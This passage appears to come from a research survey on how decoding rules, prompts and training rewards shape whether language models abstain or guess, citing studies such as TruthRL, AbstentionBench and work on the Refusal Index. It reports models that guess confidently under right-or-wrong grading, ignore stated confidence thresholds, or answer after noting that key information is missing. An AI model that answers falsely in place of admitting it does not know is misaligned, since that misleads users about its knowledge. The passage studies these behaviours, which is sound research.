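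This is good evidence that the model's internal state controls abstention under a fixed decoding rule, but weaker evidence that the state represents confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions partly by the probability of option 5, so the direction may contain a preference for or against abstaining that is separate from confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to moving probability between option 5 and the answers, which fits either explanation.

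### Thresholds stated in the prompt

Developers can also state a threshold in words and leave the model to apply it. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose option 5, which in this version meant asking a better-informed model for advice, if their confidence was below a given percentage. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Each ten-point increase in the threshold multiplied the odds of abstaining by about 1.4 for GPT-4o, 1.8 for Gemma and 1.3 for DeepSeek.

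The models responded to the instruction but did not follow it closely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of about 46%, although the instruction implied that it should switch at 80%. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, a well-calibrated model's top choice always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so GPT-4o should never have abstained at that threshold.

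The prompt's wording also affected how often the models abstained. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o made Gemma abstain less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's stronger response is therefore partly due to this selection.

Moon separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering a fixed reply. The study tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of training, on short factual questions with greedy search. Some prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rates.

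| Prompt | No stated threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by 71 percentage points at a threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect with the line and slightly reduced abstention without it. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

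Part of the increase could come from concentrating abstentions in a single wording, as a special token does. Results from other prompts suggest that permission to abstain matters at least as much. At the same threshold, asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%. Abstention was 55% when a line in the prompt permitted it without stating a threshold or limiting the format. The decoding rule stayed the same, so all these differences came from the prompts.

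*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar format, in which the model must return either a short answer or exactly "IDK". Every prompt includes the same two worked examples, and only the threshold and the question change. In one example, the question is which number an unspecified person privately chose yesterday, and the reply is "IDK".

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. This method obtained an answer, asked the model whether that answer was correct, and converted the probability of "yes" into an estimated chance of being right. It returned the answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold. The method returned answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, whereas the models answered 7% to 9% at every threshold when they applied it themselves with the added line. At 0.5, the external threshold scored clearly better,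 mainly because it allowed many more answers.

With an external threshold, a stricter setting never produces more answers, but the method still depends on good probability estimates. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than they would have by abstaining on all of them.

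## How much training and grading explain

A model that gives abstaining too little probability will answer too often, even when the decoding rule follows its probabilities exactly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that standard training and testing lead to this result.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40, and 64 on average if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

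A penalty for errors changes this. If each error costs one point, guessing brings the average score in the example down to 28, while abstaining still earns 60. Kalai and colleagues propose setting the penalty at $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold that the test states in its instructions. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

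which is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when $p > t$. A penalty of 1 therefore implies a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 implies 0.9. For a threshold of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a graded scale and may still score an abstention below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

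"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why a model would guess before anyone grades it. In its simplified account of the first stage of training, a fixed share of the responses to each question in the text are "I don't know", and the rest give the one correct answer. A model that learns this share abstains as often as the people who wrote the text, however little it knows itself. If it hasn't learned the answer, the rest of its probability goes to guesses. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the paper derives a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

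Kalai and colleagues say very little about decoding in their main text, mentioning "decoding randomness" only once, in a list of causes that other researchers have proposed. They reject the idea that writing one word at a time is to blame, since people also speak one word at a time. Their error rate is the total probability that a model gives to false statements, which is the rate under pure sampling. Greedy decoding could produce a higher or lower error rate.

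The argument about grading shows what a test-taker should do to get the best score, but not how far training pushes real models to do it. Experiments with different rewards can measure that.

### What different rewards do to abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same models with two rewards that differed only in how they treated abstentions. Its reinforcement learning method samples a group of replies to each question, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

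One reward gave +1 to a correct answer and −1 to everything else. Under this reward, an abstention can never beat the group average, because it ties when no reply is correct and falls below when any is. The other reward gave abstentions 0. An abstention then beats the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. Each abstention rate is 100% minus the published rates of right and wrong answers.

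| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" examples | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward with 0 for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, as expected from the argument about grading. The reward that gave 0 for abstaining more than tripled abstention and lowered the share of correct answers by only 1.1 points. Dropping the same number of answers at random would have lowered it by about 13 points. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples produced nearly as many abstentions but left no more correct answers than random dropping would have. Some of that loss may come from forgotten knowledge, because fine-tuning on correct answers alone also made the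 model less accurate.

Changing the reward for abstaining raised and lowered the rate. The next table gives results for the same model on one of the four sets, this time with retrieved documents. A reward of $r$ for abstaining implies a threshold of $(1+r)/2$.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
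| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

How often a model abstains depends on the grader as well as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on 96% of questions and got almost none right. The check probably marked many good answers as wrong, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering.

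The October 2026 study *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes a smaller experiment with a stated threshold. A correct answer scored $1-\tau$, a wrong one scored $-\tau$, and "IDK" scored zero, so answering raised the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded $\tau$. The researchers trained four variants of Qwen3-14B on 504 trivia questions, three times each, and tested them on 2,000 others with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

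All tests were deterministic. The original model left 20.6% of the questions unanswered, and the trained variants left between 53.7% and 72.5%. Wrong answers fell from 34% of all questions to between 6% and 14%, and correct answers fell from 45% to between 20% and 32%. The variant with the lowest error rate answered 21.5% of the questions correctly. Randomly dropping the original model's answers to reach the same abstention rate would have left 15.7% correct. Training therefore made the model somewhat more selective, but most of the change was a general shift towards abstaining.

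The planned comparisons between variants were meant to show which features of the training mattered, but their results varied too much from run to run to tell. The results are much clearer for an alternative that leaves the answering model unchanged, in which a separately trained selector decides whether to release each greedy answer. The selector released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 25.7% for a trained variant that answered almost the same share (31.0%). The selector had more questions to learn from, so the comparison is not even. It also failed to transfer to a second set of questions, taken from Google searches, where it scored below a system that always abstains.

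### Scale and reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them from 2024, on *AbstentionBench*, a collection of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. These include questions with unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts or missing details. The researchers created some of them by deleting necessary information from ordinary mathematics and science problems. A small language model classified whether each reply was an abstention, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

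The table gives average scores before and after several changes. "Abstained" is how often the model abstained on questions that called for it, and "accuracy" covers the answerable questions. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training.

| Change | Abstained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters | 66% → 68% | 70% → 74% |
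| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning training | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning training | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |
| Tülu 3 8B, preference training | 43% → 53% | 65% → 74% |
| Tülu 3 70B, preference training | 57% → 67% | 70% → 79% |
| Tülu 3 8B, right-or-wrong rewards | 53% → 51% | 74% → 75% |
| Tülu 3 70B, right-or-wrong rewards | 67% → 66% | 79% → 79% |

A fiftyfold increase in model size barely changed abstention. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 20 and 28 points, even though accuracy improved. In one case, the researchers had removed the details from a problem about a sliding ladder. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5 wrote several times that the ladder's length was missing, tried various lengths, and then gave "6*sqrt(2)" as its final answer.

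The table gives only limited evidence that right-or-wrong rewards caused these losses. Its one direct test of such rewards, on Tülu 3, showed a loss of one or two points, far less than in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. The Tülu rewards were for mathematics and for following checkable instructions, whereas Wei and colleagues used factual questions that the models often couldn't answer. Right-or-wrong rewards may be harmful mainly on questions where the model would otherwise have abstained. The reasoning version of Llama 3.3 was trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, so it could have learned to always answer without receiving such rewards itself.

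*AbstentionBench* does not cleanly test the effect of decoding settings. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. When Kirichenko and colleagues varied how long the reasoning version of Qwen2.5 could reason, they ran it at temperatures of 0 and 0.8. The trends were similar, and accuracy was generally higher at 0. They used greedy search for that model on the mathematics and science questions, so comparing it with the ordinary Qwen2.5 mixes the effects of training and decoding. The comparison for Llama 3.3 does not have this problem.

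Wei and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's leading models of 2025 on their four sets of questions. The last column of the table below shows how often each model abstained when it did not give a correct answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Abstentions among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 66.7% | 32.7% | 0.6% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 28.3% | 6.6% | 19% |
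| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | 28.6% | 20.7% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained with 0 for abstaining | 50.9% | 21.0% | 28.1% | 57% |

GPT-5 and o3 had far more knowledge than Llama but rarely abstained when they lacked the answer. Llama trained with a score of 0 for abstaining made the fewest errors, though it answered fewer questions correctly than either OpenAI model. These figures can't show whether GPT-5 assigned a low probability to abstaining or whether its decoding settings also contributed. They also predate the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

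### Abstaining on the right questions

A model can abstain more often without getting any better at choosing when to abstain. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called the Refusal Index to separate the two. Despite its name, the index concerns lack of knowledge, not harmful requests. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to abstain on harder questions, and an index of 0 means its abstentions are unrelated to difficulty.

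Estimating both probabilities directly would take many samples per question, so Pan and colleagues run the test only twice. The model may abstain in the first run. In the second, it has to answer the questions on which it abstained, which shows whether it would have been wrong. The method then assumes that each question has a hidden tendency to make the model abstain and a hidden difficulty, that these follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and that the model abstains or errs when the relevant value passes a threshold. It finds the $\rho$ that best fits the counts and converts it to a rank correlation:

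$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

Suppose a model abstains on 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 wrong if it answered them all. If it abstained at random, about 25 of its abstentions would be on questions it would get wrong, and the index would be 0. If about 33 were, the index would be about 0.48, which is the average that Pan and colleagues found for five open models on questions drawn from Wikipedia. A model with this index abstains on many questions it could have answered and answers many that it gets wrong.

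Pan and colleagues tested whether caution improves a model's choice of which questions to skip by giving models four prompts that encouraged abstention to different degrees. For the five models they analysed in detail, the standard deviation across prompts was 39% of the mean for the abstention rate but only 9% for the index. Gemma 3 12B was less stable, at 76% and 23%. A more cautious prompt therefore mostly makes a model abstain more often, with little effect on which questions it is most inclined to skip.

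Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index across the 16 models, and the developer was a better predictor. The two Claude models tested scored highest, while the Gemini and GPT-4.1 models scored lower than their accuracy predicted. These differences between developers suggest that training is the cause, though the study can't show which part of training. The index was lower when a supplied passage didn't contain the answer (0.32) or contained contradictory answers (0.24).

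### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The next table collects results from studies that changed only the decoding rule, only the prompt or only the training. All figures are percentage-point changes in abstention.

| What changed | Test | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Restricting output to permitted names, when "None" was correct | −29.5 to +1.5 | Lee |
| Decoding | Temperature from 0 to 2, with an "Unknown" option | at most 7.4 | Ling and colleagues |
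| Decoding | Greedy search to temperature 2, harmful requests | −3.5 | Howard and colleagues |
| Prompt | Stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, two trained variants | +2.0 and +2.2 | *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* |
| Prompt | Adding a line that offers "I abstain" | +71 | Moon |
| Prompt | Instruction to abstain, unanswerable questions | +75 | *When to Speak, When to Abstain* |
| Training | Right-or-wrong reward, factual questions | −14.8 | Wei and colleagues |
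| Training | Reward with 0 for abstaining, factual questions | +33.7 | Wei and colleagues |
| Training | Reward with a stated threshold, trivia | +33 to +52 | *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* |
| Training | Reasoning training, Llama 3.3 70B | −20 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Training | Preference training, Tülu 3 | +10 | Kirichenko and colleagues |

Prompts and training often changed abstention by tens of points, while temperature changed it by less than eight. The large effect in Lee's study came from a tight restriction on the output format, which ordinary chat doesn't have. Slobodkin and colleagues also found a much larger effect from a prompt than from a change in beam search, but they measured it with an F1 score, so their result isn't in this table.

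The studies used different models and questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The selection also favours prompts and training, because researchers designed most of those interventions to increase abstention, whereas nobody chose a temperature of 2 for that purpose. Temperature is a weak test of the decoding explanation when a model abstains mostly on questions where abstaining already has a high probability, as in Ling and colleagues' study. None of the decoding rows compares a practical decoding rule with pure sampling on factual questions where the model abstains in its own words.

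### How a decoding rule can hide or exaggerate what training did

Proponents of the decoding explanation point out that training sets the probabilities, but the decoding rule determines how often a less likely response is produced. Suppose a model can either abstain, in one fixed wording, or give a single answer, and its probability of abstaining is spread evenly between 0 and 0.25 over 100 questions. Further training then raises that probability by 0.25 on every question. Under pure sampling, the number of abstentions rises from about 12 to about 37. Under greedy search it stays at zero, because answering is still more likely on every question, and a developer who tested only greedy output would conclude that the training had failed.

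Another 0.25 would raise the range to between 0.5 and 0.75. Pure sampling would then abstain on about 62 questions and greedy search on all 100. Under greedy search, the same amount of training can therefore have no visible effect or a very large one, depending on where the probabilities start. The October 2026 study used deterministic tests, so its increase of 33 to 52 points may be larger or smaller than the change in the model's probabilities. The effects of training and decoding don't simply add up, and a large training effect under greedy search doesn't mean that greedy search was harmless before the training.

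Decoding also affects what a model can learn from rewards. In the October 2026 study, the model was trained on groups of eight replies sampled at a temperature of 0.8. If all eight are answers, the penalty for errors lowers every score by the same amount, so the model learns nothing from it about when to abstain. A model that abstains with probability 0.01 produces at least one abstention in about 8% of such groups at a temperature of 1. At 0.8, this falls to about 2.5% if the only alternative to abstaining is a single answer. Sampling at a lower temperature during training can therefore help keep rare abstentions rare.

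This reply has a limit, because a decoding rule can't remove more abstention than the model's probabilities contain. Wei and colleagues measured the share of abstentions among the responses the model sampled during training, and under the right-or-wrong reward it quickly fell to almost zero. The reward had evidently removed most of the probability of abstaining, so the decoding rule had little left to suppress.

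Majority voting samples several replies and returns the most common answer. Before the extra training, Llama 3.1 8B abstained more often with this method as the number of replies grew. After fine-tuning or training with right-or-wrong rewards, it almost never abstained, regardless of the number of replies. Voting also keeps only the leading option, and before the extra training it favoured abstaining, presumably because the wrong answers differed from one another.

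Whether a model abstains can depend heavily on the rule for choosing its answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, as a day and month in digits, and only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Suppose a similar model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 and divides the rest evenly among the 365 dates. With pure sampling, it abstains one time in ten. With voting, which chooses the most common answer from a large number of samples, it almost always abstains, because each date has a probability of only about 0.25%.

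Whether greedy search abstains depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If the day is a single token, such as "15", each day has a probability of about 3%, and greedy search abstains. If each digit is a separate token, "1" has a probability of about 30%, because it begins ten different days, and greedy search gives a date. The model's knowledge and its total probability of abstaining are the same in both cases.

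The choice of decoding rule can also make a model abstain on the wrong questions. With two options and no ties, changing the temperature doesn't change how questions rank by their probability of abstaining. Differences in wording can reverse that ranking. In the bird examples, greedy search answered when the total probability of abstaining was 0.6 and abstained when it was 0.3.

Pan and colleagues nearly collected the data needed to measure this on real questions. To check their index, they asked models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and recorded how often the models abstained. That frequency estimates the abstention mass if sampling wasn't truncated. Adding a greedy run with the same prompt and questions would give the decoder bias for each question.
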